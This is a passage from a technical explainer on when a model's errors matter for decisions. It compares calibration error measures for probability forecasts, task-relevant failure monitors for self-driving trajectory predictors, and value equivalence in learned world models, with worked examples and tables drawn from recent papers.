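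The same calculation can justify deferring when no test has failed. In the ruinous example, a 0.3% risk is still plausible after 1,000 clean trials. At that risk, the agent would lose about 2,990 per action on average, while deferring would give up a gain of at most 10 and take the mentor's time.

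## Probability forecasts: error measures that bound the loss and can be estimated

To check whether a model failure could change its best action, an agent needs a list of plausible errors, and someone has to judge what belongs on it. If the model gives probabilities and the agent later learns what happened, the agent can instead compare forecasts with outcomes to estimate how much loss the errors could cause.

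A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Let f(X) be the forecast made from information X, and let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Calibration then means

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

Forecasts can be calibrated without being informative, for example by giving every patient the average risk. But anyone can safely act on calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit as "no surprises" (the average loss is what the forecasts implied) and "no regrets" (no other way of using those forecasts would have reduced the average loss).

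### The same error near the cutoff and far from it

Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose forecast risk is at least 20%. This is the right cutoff if the loss is 0.8 for leaving a sick patient untreated and 0.2 for treating a healthy one. In the table below, every forecast is 10 percentage points too low.

| Forecast | True risk | Doctor's action | Best action | Extra loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
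| 5% | 15% | Don't treat | Don't treat | 0 |
| 15% | 25% | Don't treat | Treat | 0.05 |
| 60% | 70% | Treat | Treat | 0 |

The error increases the loss only when the cutoff lies between the forecast and the true risk. The extra loss is then the distance from the true risk to the cutoff, here 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, set two requirements for a measure of miscalibration. It must be actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees that people who act on the forecasts lose little by doing so. It must also be testable, meaning that an analyst can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, whatever process generates the data.

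### Expected calibration error: actionable but not testable

The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between the forecast and the true frequency:

ECE = E| E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |

The ECE is 0.10 for the patients in the table. It is useful for decisions because a forecast leads to the wrong decision only when the cutoff lies between the forecast and the actual frequency, so the extra loss can't exceed the gap between them. If the costs of the two possible mistakes add up to 1, as they do for the doctor, no other way of using the forecasts can reduce the average loss by more than the ECE.

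The ECE is hard to estimate. Many models give forecasts to so many decimal places that no two patients get the same one, and one patient's outcome is almost no evidence of the true frequency at that forecast. If all the forecasts are close to 50%, for example, the outcomes might be fair coin tosses, and the ECE would be almost zero. But the later decimals of the forecast might instead determine each outcome completely, and the ECE would be about 0.5. As long as no forecast repeats, the record can look like a series of coin tosses in both cases.

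*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) makes this result precise for the squared gap. If the possible forecasts include a range around 50%, for any estimator there is some process for which its average estimate is wrong by at least 0.125, however large the sample. An agent can't use such a measure to decide when to defer, even if it bounds the loss well, because the agent can't tell whether the measure's value is large or small.

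In practice, analysts sort the forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. Errors in opposite directions within a bin can then cancel. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, the true risk alternates between 20 percentage points above the forecast and 20 below it. With 100 such cycles across the range of forecasts, the average squared gap is 0.04, but a measure with ten bins gives at most 0.004. Using more bins leaves fewer observations in each, so chance makes even a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

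Chatterjee and Barber instead sort the forecasts, multiply each forecast's error by its neighbour's, and average the products. On average, this estimate never overstates the squared gap. With 20,000 forecasts in the example above, it would understate the gap by at most about 0.004. It can still miss errors that alternate faster than the data can resolve. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) offers a way around this for anyone who can alter the forecasts, because perturbing them slightly can make the relation between forecast and frequency smooth enough to bound the error.

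### Distance from calibration: testable but not actionable

Another measure is the distance from calibration, the average amount by which the forecasts differ from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated forecaster. Rossellini and colleagues show that a small distance can still allow large losses. In a version of their example, 75 of every 100 patients are sick. The model gives each sick patient a risk of 74.9% and each healthy one a risk of 75.1%. Changing every forecast to 75% would make the model calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. But a doctor who treats patients whose forecast risk is at least 75% would treat all 25 healthy patients and none of the 75 sick ones.

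The ECE in this example is 0.376, which correctly indicates a large possible loss. The distance stays small because a slight change in the forecasts changes it only slightly, whereas the same change can flip a decision that depends on a cutoff.

Rossellini and colleagues classify the distance as testable, citing earlier work that estimates it from n observations with an error of order 1/√n. But *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) shows that the number of observations required can grow with the square root of the number of distinct inputs. A closely related version that uses only the forecasts and outcomes avoids this problem.

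### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that meets both requirements, with a limit on the first. For any interval I of forecasts, they add up the errors of the forecasts inside it, letting positive and negative ones cancel, and divide by the total number of forecasts. Cutoff calibration error is the largest result, ignoring its sign, over all intervals:

Cutoff error = max over I of | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I} ] |

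The term 1{f(X) in I} is 1 when the forecast is in the interval and 0 otherwise. To see how the cutoff error bounds the loss, suppose the doctor would have done better with a cutoff of 12% instead of 20%. The two cutoffs give different decisions only for patients with forecasts between 12% and 20%. Treating such a patient reduces the loss by Y − 0.20 on average. This reduction is less than Y − f(X) because the patient's forecast is below 0.20. The total saving therefore can't exceed the cutoff error.

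No monotone adjustment of the forecasts, meaning one that never changes direction, can reduce the average loss by more than twice the cutoff error. For a yes-or-no decision, an adjustment that preserves the order of the forecasts is equivalent to moving the cutoff. Rossellini and colleagues consider monotone adjustments a sensible standard because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

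An analyst can estimate the cutoff error by computing the same maximum from a sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is off by no more than

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

For 95% confidence, this is about 0.22 with 10,000 observations and 0.022 with a million. The formula is very conservative because it has to hold for every possible process. In simulations in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026), estimates from 1,000 observations had a standard deviation of only 0.012 to 0.016.

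Gopalan and colleagues explain why the restriction to monotone adjustments helps. A family of adjustments is hard to test when its members can cross a cutoff in many different ways, and a monotone function crosses only once. Families whose members cross a limited number of times can also be tested. But functions with a gentle slope can cross any number of times, so the loss relative to all such functions is impossible to estimate reliably. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends the approach to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes by checking intervals of predicted utility.

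### Correcting the forecasts

If a forecaster is miscalibrated, an analyst can use past outcomes to correct its forecasts. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the outcomes by forecast and averages neighbouring groups whenever the group with higher forecasts has the lower frequency. For example, if the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the corrected probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the cutoff error of the corrected forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past outcomes, whatever process generates the data.

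Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve instead, and has no such guarantee. If the true relation has a different shape, the model class is misspecified. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four possible forecasts in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. They also propose a modified version that controls the cutoff error.

Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, that isotonic regression controls the ECE too when outcomes are yes or no. A million observations can produce only about 8,800 different steps, so steps pool more than 100 outcomes on average. This doesn't contradict the result that ECE is untestable, because that result depends on forecasts that hardly ever repeat. The bound on the ECE shrinks slowly, at order √(ln n)/n^(1/6) for n observations, so halving it takes more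 than 64 times as much data, although Rossellini and colleagues expect the true rate to be faster.

### Decision makers who could do more than move a cutoff

Cutoff error can be small even when the forecasts lead to many avoidable mistakes. In Chatterjee and Barber's alternating example, with forecasts spread evenly between 20% and 80%, the errors cancel over any interval longer than half a cycle, so the cutoff error is only 0.001. Someone with a cutoff of 50% can therefore gain almost nothing by moving it, but if they knew the pattern, they could treat patients in some narrow bands of forecasts and not in others, which would reduce the average loss by about 0.033.

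Bairaktari and colleagues want a guarantee that covers both such rules and decisions with any number of actions. They use swap regret, the most an agent could have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, such as taking an umbrella every time it had left one at home. They prove that no testable measure can bound swap regret for an agent that acts on the exact forecasts. If every forecast is different and leads to a different action, a better action can be chosen for each case in hindsight, even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

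Their solution is to have the agent round the forecasts before acting, so that many cases share an action. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), works as follows:

1. Choose a grid with steps of 1/m, where m is a power of two, and randomly round each forecast to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged.
2. Find how often the event occurred at each grid point.
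3. For each possible cutoff, add up how far these frequencies lie on the wrong side of it, weighted by the share of forecasts at each point and ignoring discrepancies of up to one step. Take the largest total.
4. Repeat for other grids, and choose the one that minimizes the larger of this total and 1/m. That minimum is the SCDL.

If the agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and it rounds its forecasts in the same way, its swap regret is at most four times the SCDL. With an SCDL of 0.05, for example, it would round to multiples of 1/32 and have a swap regret of at most 0.2.

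| Measure | What a small value rules out | Estimation error with n observations |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | A much better use of the forecasts | May never shrink |
| Distance from calibration (forecast-and-outcome version) | No large loss | About 1/√n |
| Cutoff error | A much better monotone adjustment | About 1/√n |
| ECE of rounded forecasts | Large swap regret, if the agent rounds | About 1/n^(1/3) |
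| SCDL | Large swap regret, if the agent rounds | About 1/√n, times a power of ln n |

Reducing the estimation error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data for the ECE of rounded forecasts, but only somewhat more than 100 times as much for SCDL. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that for any measure with this guarantee, the estimation error can't shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. In their simulations, cutoff error and SCDL both tracked swap regret well for an ordinary forecaster. When they replaced each of its forecasts f with 1 − f, cutoff error no longer tracked swap regret, but SCDL still did so moderately well.

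### Deferring when the estimate is too high

Rossellini and colleagues describe a procedure that fits a model on half the data and estimates its cutoff error on the other half. It keeps the model only if the estimate plus the margin for sampling error is below a chosen tolerance, and otherwise falls back on a constant forecast. An agent could adapt this procedure by deferring instead of using the constant. Like the drug researchers' swapped test, it requires evidence that the model is good enough, so an agent with a good model defers less as data accumulate and the margin shrinks.

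The tolerance has to reflect the stakes, because the guarantee assumes that the costs of the two mistakes add up to 1. They add up to 10 for the harmless error (a forecast of 0.50 instead of 0.51) and to 1,000,000 for the ruinous one (one in a million instead of one in ten thousand). The cutoff errors are 0.01 and about 0.0001, so judging by them alone would make the harmless error look worse. Multiplying twice the cutoff error by the sum of the costs gives a maximum loss per decision of 0.2 for the harmless error and 198 for the ruinous one. The actual losses are 0 and 90.

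The margin matters most when the agent has seen no disasters. After 1,000 trials without one, its estimated cutoff error is one in a million, and the ruinous model would pass if there were no margin. With the margin, the agent defers, but it would keep deferring for far too long even if the model were right. To show that it loses at most 10 per action, it would need a cutoff error below 0.000005, and the general formula gives a margin that small only after about 20 trillion observations. Testing the disaster risk directly against its break-even point takes only about 300,000 observations, because the test checks the one cutoff this agent uses, while the general formula has to cover every forecaster and every cutoff.

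## Self-driving cars: flagging only the mispredictions that harm the plan

Calibration measures describe a forecaster's record over thousands of outcomes, but a self-driving car has to judge a single prediction within seconds, while acting on it. In many designs, a perception module locates the other road users, a prediction module forecasts where each will go over the next few seconds, and a planning module chooses the car's path. The predictor is usually a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Its forecasts are often wrong because people are hard to predict, so a car that handed control to a human after every wrong forecast would rarely drive itself.

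Many of these errors do no harm. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car that the predictor expects to stay in its lane. If the car instead turns into the self-driving vehicle's lane, the plan becomes dangerous, which is a reason to intervene. The forecast is also wrong if the car turns the other way, but that leaves the road clearer than the planner expected, so there is no reason to intervene.

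### More accurate predictions don't always improve the driving

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) paired several predictors with two planners in 50 simulated scenes where road users had to react to one another. One planner accounts for several possible futures at once, and it drove well as long as the average position error stayed below about 1.3 metres. The other plans around the single most likely future, and more accurate predictions helped it little. It collided in 12% of scenes even when given other road users' exact future paths. Cutting one predictor's size by 86% made its forecasts slightly less accurate, yet the first planner's collision rate fell from 8% to 2%, though this drop from four scenes to one could be chance.

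Perfect predictions can make driving worse. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested planners on 80 difficult scenes. One planner scored 37 out of 100 with its own learned predictions, 25 with perfect ones and 22 with none. It evidently needed predictions but could not make good use of accurate ones. The harm from a prediction error therefore depends on the planner as well as the error, so a monitor that measures only the error can't detect that harm. In learned world models too, lower prediction error doesn't always lead to better plans.

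### Using the plan's cost as the test quantity

Farid and colleagues' detector checks the cost of the plan instead. The planner already gives every possible path a cost, which adds up penalties for such things as getting close to other road users, straying from the route and braking hard. The detector uses that cost as follows:

1. When the car makes a plan, the predictor supplies M possible future paths for each nearby road user.
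2. For each moment in the next few seconds, the detector computes what the plan would cost under each of those paths. This gives M predicted costs.
3. When the moment arrives, it computes the cost again from where everyone actually is.
4. It raises an alarm if no more than n of the predicted costs are higher than the observed one.

This works like a posterior predictive check with the loss as its test quantity. It flags only unusually high losses, so it raises no alarm when a car turns out of the way and lowers the loss. The planner needs the sampled paths and their losses anyway, and the check itself takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

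The detector is meant to fire when the observed cost falls in the top fraction p of the predicted costs, such as the top 5%. It has only M samples from the predicted distribution, so it can misjudge where the top 5% begins. Farid and colleagues prove these limits on the two kinds of mistake:

P(false alarm) ≤ Σ (i = 0 to n) C(M, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(M − i)

P(missed alarm) ≤ Σ (i = n + 1 to M) C(M, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(M − i)

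Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. Each sample has a probability p of landing in the top fraction, so the number that land there follows a binomial distribution. A false alarm can happen only if at most n samples land there, and a missed alarm only if at least n + 1 do. Exactly one of these conditions must hold, so the two limits add up to one.

Suppose p is 5% and M is 59. If the detector fires only when the observed cost is at least as high as every predicted cost (n = 0), the limit is 4.8% for false alarms and 95.2% for missed alarms. If n is 6, these limits are 97.3% and 2.7%. A designer therefore can't have a strong guarantee against both kinds of mistake.

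In practice the detector does much better than the limits, which have to hold even for an observed cost right at the edge of the top 5%. For a cost in the middle of the predicted distribution, the chance of a false alarm with n = 6 is below one in a billion. The proof covers only sampling error. It doesn't show that costs in the predictor's top 5% are harmful, or that harmful costs will fall there.

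### How the detector compares with other monitors

Farid and colleagues tested how well the alarms match real danger by running their detector on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving, with simulated road users that could react to the car. They divided the scenarios into 2,568 short periods and labelled each by eye, without looking at the planner's costs. Only 3.5% of the periods contained a harmful misprediction.

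The table below gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful period above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The error rates use each monitor's best threshold on the same data, so they somewhat understate the errors to expect on new data.

| Monitor | What triggers an alarm | AUROC | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
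| Farid and colleagues' detector | The cost ranks among the highest predicted | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial degradation test | Costs rise at some of the time steps | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform degradation test | The weighted average cost rises | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | A collision is near if everyone keeps their speed and heading | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability | Another road user could cause a collision by trying to | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
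| Likelihood | The predictor gave the actual position a low probability | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The first three monitors compare the plan's cost with its predicted cost. Their scores are close, so most of their advantage seems to come from using the cost rather than from the particular statistic. The likelihood monitor, the ordinary fit test in this group, does worst by a wide margin.

Harmful mispredictions are so rare that even the best monitor mostly raises needless alarms. Over 2,568 periods, its 8.4% false-alarm rate produces about 210 needless alarms, alongside about 80 justified ones. The likelihood monitor raises about 1,140 needless alarms and 70 justified ones. Farid and colleagues also ran the monitors on recordings of human drivers who had no collisions. The likelihood monitor flagged 58.5% of the periods, while their own detector flagged 5% to 7%, depending on its settings.

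They also tried setting the detector from the formulas alone, to limit missed alarms to 5%, but it missed 13.9%. The limit applies to costs in the top 5% of the predictions, but the best threshold on the hand-labelled data was roughly the top 35%. They had chosen 5% because statisticians commonly use it.

Other misses happened because the predictor was very uncertain. Its predicted costs were so spread out that a dangerous outcome did not stand out among them, which means that vague predictions can prevent alarms.

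### Regret: would another action have been better?

A high cost is not always a reason to blame the prediction. A car boxed in by traffic may face a high cost whatever it does. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, therefore measure prediction failures by the robot's regret:

regret = max over a of R(a, h) − R(â, h)

Here R is the planner's reward, h is what the people around the robot actually did, â is the action the robot took, and a ranges over the actions it could have taken. If the robot still took the best available action, the regret is zero, however large the misprediction was.

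Nakamura and colleagues found two problems with this formula. It needs a reward function, which some planners lack because they are generative models that imitate recorded behaviour. Also, the same difference in reward may be more serious in one scene than in another. In one simulated scene, the robot car predicted that a stopped truck would pull away, started to change lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved hard to avoid traffic at an intersection. The two decisions had similar raw regrets, 11.4 and 11.7, although Nakamura and colleagues consider the first much worse.

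They replace the reward with the probability that the planner would choose an action if it knew what everyone was going to do. For a planner with a reward function, this is

P(a | h) = exp(R(a, h)) / Σ exp(R(a′, h))

where the sum runs over all candidate actions a′. The generalized regret is then

max over a of P(a | h) − P(â | h)

The score always lies between 0 and 1. The crash now scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34, which matches the intended ranking. For a planner without a reward function, the probabilities are estimated by sampling from the planner many times.

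The new scores don't rank the scenes by how bad the outcome was, though. If an action's reward is 11.4 below the best, the formula makes it about 90,000 times less probable than the best. The robot's action therefore has practically zero probability in both scenes, so the regret is practically equal to the probability of the best action. The crash scores higher because the best action stood out more from the alternatives.

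Generalized regret discards the size of the reward difference, which is the most important number for an agent with high stakes. With only two possible actions, a reward difference of 10 already gives a generalized regret of 0.9999, and a difference of 1,000,000 can raise it only to 1. The metric is useful for finding scenes where the robot made a clearly bad choice, but a rule for deferring would also need the raw losses.

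### The always-alarm problem returns

Nakamura and colleagues simulated 96 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, starting from real traffic situations, and used several measures to identify prediction failures. They took the 20 scenes that scored highest on average displacement error, the usual measure of how far predicted positions are from the actual ones, and the 20 that scored highest on each version of regret.

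The two versions of regret shared 95% of their scenes, but displacement error shared only 35% of its scenes with them. Two random sets of 20 scenes out of 96 would overlap by about 21% on average, so a large prediction error was only a weak sign of a bad decision. In one scene with a large error and low regret, most of the error came from a faraway vehicle that the robot kept predicting would change lanes.

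Farid and colleagues' yes-or-no detector flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues think this happened because the simulated drivers behaved differently from the real traffic the predictor had learned from. The predicted rewards would then have been so far from the actual ones that every outcome looked abnormal. They did not test this explanation separately. The length of the scenes may also have contributed, since a detector that checks repeatedly over 20 seconds has many chances to raise a flag.

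If their explanation is right, this is the always-alarm problem again, but it did not need a large dataset because the error was large from the start and the detector set its threshold from the faulty model's own predictions. Suppose the predictor expects costs between 1 and 2 in every scene, while the real costs lie between 3 and 4. Every observed cost then exceeds every predicted one, even in scenes where the car took the best available path. Measuring the error in units of cost does not prevent this, because a model can be wrong about the cost of every action and still rank the actions correctly.

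Regret avoids the problem by comparing actions under what people actually did, so the predictor's predictions don't affect how those actions are scored. But a rule that flags the 20 scenes with the highest regret will flag 20 whether the robot drove well or badly in all of them, so it doesn't show how many of the failures matter.

### A robot in a corridor and a retrained predictor

Nakamura and colleagues also tested generalized regret on a small wheeled robot with a generative planner. The robot had to reach a goal, or a backup location if a pedestrian was about to block its way. They report three encounters:

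| What the robot predicted | What happened | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The person would block its goal (correct) | The robot avoided the person | 0.078 |
| The person would walk straight ahead (wrong) | The robot reached its goal anyway | 0.053 |
| The person would block its goal (wrong) | The robot collided with the person, who had walked straight ahead | 0.307 |

The harmless misprediction scored no higher than the correct prediction. The measure worked without a reward function in these three encounters, though so few can only illustrate it.

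Regret can also help choose training data. Nakamura and colleagues set aside 20 of the 96 simulated scenes for testing, including three with high regret, and retrained part of the predictor on different selections from the other 76. The table shows the average collision cost in the three high-regret test scenes.

| Retraining data | Collision cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 lowest-regret scenes | 7.5 | 0.019 |
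| 20 random scenes | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 highest-regret scenes | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 scenes | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the 20 highest-regret scenes reduced the collision cost by 65%. About half of that reduction probably came from training on the simulator's traffic at all, since retraining on 20 random scenes brought the cost down to 7.2. Regret fell just as far with random scenes as with high-regret ones. These figures come from only three test scenes, so their exact values mean little, but the high-regret scenes did clearly better on collisions across three training runs. Retraining on the high-regret scenes made almost no difference to the collision cost in the 17 low-regret test scenes.

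The retraining worked only after Nakamura and colleagues removed the part of the predictor's original training objective that penalized it for predicting collisions with the robot. Many of the high-regret scenes contained such collisions, so the penalty kept the predictor from learning what had happened. With the full original objective, the collision cost rose to 14.5.

### What regret in hindsight can't do

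Regret depends on what people did after the robot chose its action, so the robot can't compute it in time to defer. The calculation also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way if the robot had acted differently. That is often false in traffic, because a driver may brake when another car pulls out.

Hindsight also mixes bad luck with bad predictions. With the harmless error (an estimate of 0.50 when the true probability is 0.51), acting is the right choice, but the event fails to occur 49% of the time, and the agent's regret is then 4. Its regret averages 1.96 per action, although no better policy exists. With the ruinous error (an estimate of one in a million when the true probability is one in ten thousand), regret is zero in each of 1,000 trials in which the event does not occur. To judge a model, an agent would have to average the losses over what could have happened,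 which requires another model.

Nakamura and colleagues name three further limits. The designer has to choose how many scenes count as failures, and a poor choice will lead to flagging harmless scenes or missing serious ones. A generative planner's probabilities may be unreliable in situations unlike its training data, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest adding a detector for such situations. The record of what people did comes from the robot's own sensors, so if its perception system missed a pedestrian, the robot may score well on regret even though it drove at that person.

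### Monitors that work in real time

Nakamura and colleagues left real-time monitors to future work, and some newer monitors still track prediction error itself. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, detect changes in the error while allowing for driving conditions in which it is normally high or low. This reduces false alarms about the predictor, but it doesn't distinguish the car that turns towards the vehicle from the one that turns away. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also monitors the prediction itself.

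Other methods monitor the plan itself. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a small network to estimate a planner's collision loss from the planner's internal signals, before anyone knows the outcome. *ARGUS* (2025) describes a system that checks each planned path for hazards and takes control when it classifies the car as unsafe. Across three driving systems, it prevented 64% of safety violations.

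In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared the information a monitor could use to predict when a self-driving car's plan will fail. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from a human driver's path or introduced a collision. Measuring how unusual the scene looked to the planner predicted these failures little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. A monitor that saw only the car's own motion, its driving command and its planned path reached 0.90.

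That success depends partly on the definition of failure. When Advani and colleagues defined failure instead as a planned path that would come within a metre of another road user, the same kind of monitor scored only 0.70. These near misses are harder to predict than departures from a human's path, but they are what a passenger would want the monitor to catch.

A monitor can also take its threshold from recorded outcomes instead of the model's own predictions. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, give a model a camera image with the planned path drawn on it to estimate the risk of a collision. They set the threshold using past paths that led to collisions, so that the monitor should miss at most 10% of such paths. This lets the designer set the alarm threshold directly according to how much is at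 stake, provided that future collisions resemble past ones.

In unseen simulated scenarios, the monitor flagged 89.6% of the dangerous paths with one model and 88.4% with another. Without calibration, the models had flagged 4.6% and 39.1%. But the monitor also flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths. Calibration can limit missed dangers, but it causes needless alarms if the underlying model can't distinguish safe paths from dangerous ones. When Marques and colleagues calibrated the models' own safety scores, without an extra classifier trained on outcomes, the monitor flagged over 95% of safe paths.

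A correct alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates robot monitors together with the interventions they trigger. It returns the robot to an earlier state, tries different responses and compares how much it then takes to complete the task. This comes close to testing whether a model is actionably wrong, because an alarm counts in the monitor's favour only if intervening does better than carrying on. The method requires replaying the same moment, which developers can do in a test but not in traffic.

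## Learned world models: prediction error and the quality of plans

A learned world model predicts how the agent's whole situation will change under each action it might take, whereas a self-driving car's predictor forecasts what other road users will do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of a world model. The first turns the history of observations into an internal state, and the second uses that state and a proposed action to predict the next state, the reward and sometimes a safety cost. Developers usually train neural networks on recorded experience to do both.

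To plan, the agent runs the model forward on many action sequences and scores the predicted outcomes. A common planner, the cross-entropy method, samples a few hundred sequences, keeps the best tenth, samples new ones close to those, and repeats. The agent carries out the first part of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Because the planner only compares sequences, a prediction error matters only if it changes a comparison. Even so, developers usually train and select world models by their prediction error.

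### The Bellman update and value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out what a model has to get right for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update. Let v(s) be a guess at the total reward the agent will collect from state s onwards, and let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The update improves the guess by looking one step ahead:

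T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ]

A is the action that π chooses in s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Repeating the update from any starting guess leads to the policy's value, which is the average discounted reward it collects. The agent takes r and the probabilities of S′ from its model, so a wrong model can produce wrong updates. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

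For example, suppose a robot in a hall gets a reward of 10 for reaching its charging dock. Each attempt by the direct route subtracts 1 from its reward and succeeds half the time. Each attempt by a detour subtracts 2 and succeeds 90% of the time. After a failure, the robot is back in the hall and tries again. The state also includes a lamp, which has a 90% chance of switching on or off at every step and affects nothing else. The discount factor is 0.9.

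The robot's model is right about the routes but gives the lamp only a 50% chance of switching. Starting from a guess of 10 for the dock and 0 for the hall, the updates for the hall are

- direct route: −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 3.5
- detour: −2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 6.1

The lamp's probabilities don't affect the calculation because the guess is the same whether the lamp is on or off. Repeating the updates gives a value of 6.36 for always taking the direct route and 6.70 for always taking the detour, so the robot correctly chooses the detour.

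A fit test on the full state would soon reject this model. The lamp typically switches 18 times in 20 steps, but the chance of 18 or more switches under the model is 0.0002. The table compares this model with a second one, which is right about the lamp but gives the detour a 75% chance of success. The detour is worth only 6.13 under the second model, so the robot takes the direct route.

| | Wrong about the lamp | Wrong about the detour |
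|---|---|---|
| Model's probability (true value) | 50% (90%) | 75% (90%) |
| Chance, under the model, of 18 or more in 20 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
| Route chosen | Detour | Direct |
| Loss per trip | 0 | 0.34 |

With 20 observations of each, a 5% test rejects the harmless model and passes the harmful one.

The model with the wrong lamp is equivalent to the truth only for functions that ignore the lamp. For example, if the lamp is off now, a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 otherwise adds 0.81 to the true update but only 0.45 to the model's. Each function or policy added to the sets can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues show that, with a finite number of states, only the true model remains once the sets contain one policy for each action and as many independent functions as there are states. Value equivalence is then as strict as a full fit test.

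They also show that a model class can contain a value-equivalent model that maximum likelihood fitting does not select, because likelihood measures accuracy about everything. In their experiments on small tasks, such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained by likelihood. The advantage was greatest when the model was too small to describe the whole environment. So a misspecified class can still contain a model that is good enough for the task, but that model may not be the one that fits best.

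*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement. A model is proper value equivalent if it gives every policy in a chosen set its true value, even if its updates on other functions are wrong. The model can predict anything about a feature that has no effect on those values. If the set contains every deterministic policy, the best policy under the model is also the best in the real environment. Leaving out a single policy can break this guarantee, since that policy might be the only optimal one.

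The model with the wrong lamp does not quite qualify. Starting with the lamp on, a policy of taking the direct route when the lamp is on and the detour when it is off is worth 6.50, but the model estimates 6.46. The robot still plans correctly, because always taking the detour is worth more than either figure. But someone who wants to ignore the lamp has to know that the best policy doesn't depend on it.

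### Errors on features the planner does not use

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests 55 world models of an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key (two numbers each), whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe features such as a colour and two distracting objects. Decision-relevant prediction error is the average squared error in the six relevant numbers over ten predicted steps.

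Forty-eight of the models were exact simulations to which Wang and colleagues added controlled amounts of noise. Three of them show how much the location of an error can matter:

| Noise added | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant features only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant features | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. Part of this result follows from the design. The planner uses only the six relevant features, so noise on the others could not have changed its plans. Less obviously, small errors on relevant features were also harmless. The planner rounds positions to whole cells, and success stayed at 97% with noise of up to a tenth of a cell per step, then fell to 37% at about a third of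 a cell.

The other seven models were neural networks, and neither kind of error ranked them reliably. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error reached the goal only 4% of the time. In a separate case, a network was trained on random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that picking up the key lets the agent open the door. It therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. As with the agent that has seen no disasters, a small average error over typical experience can hide an error about a rare event on which success depends.

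The measure also requires knowing which features matter. Counting one irrelevant feature as relevant weakened the correlation across the 48 simulated models from −0.98 to −0.45. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate relevance from data, but their method put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant features, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did.

### Better predictions without better plans

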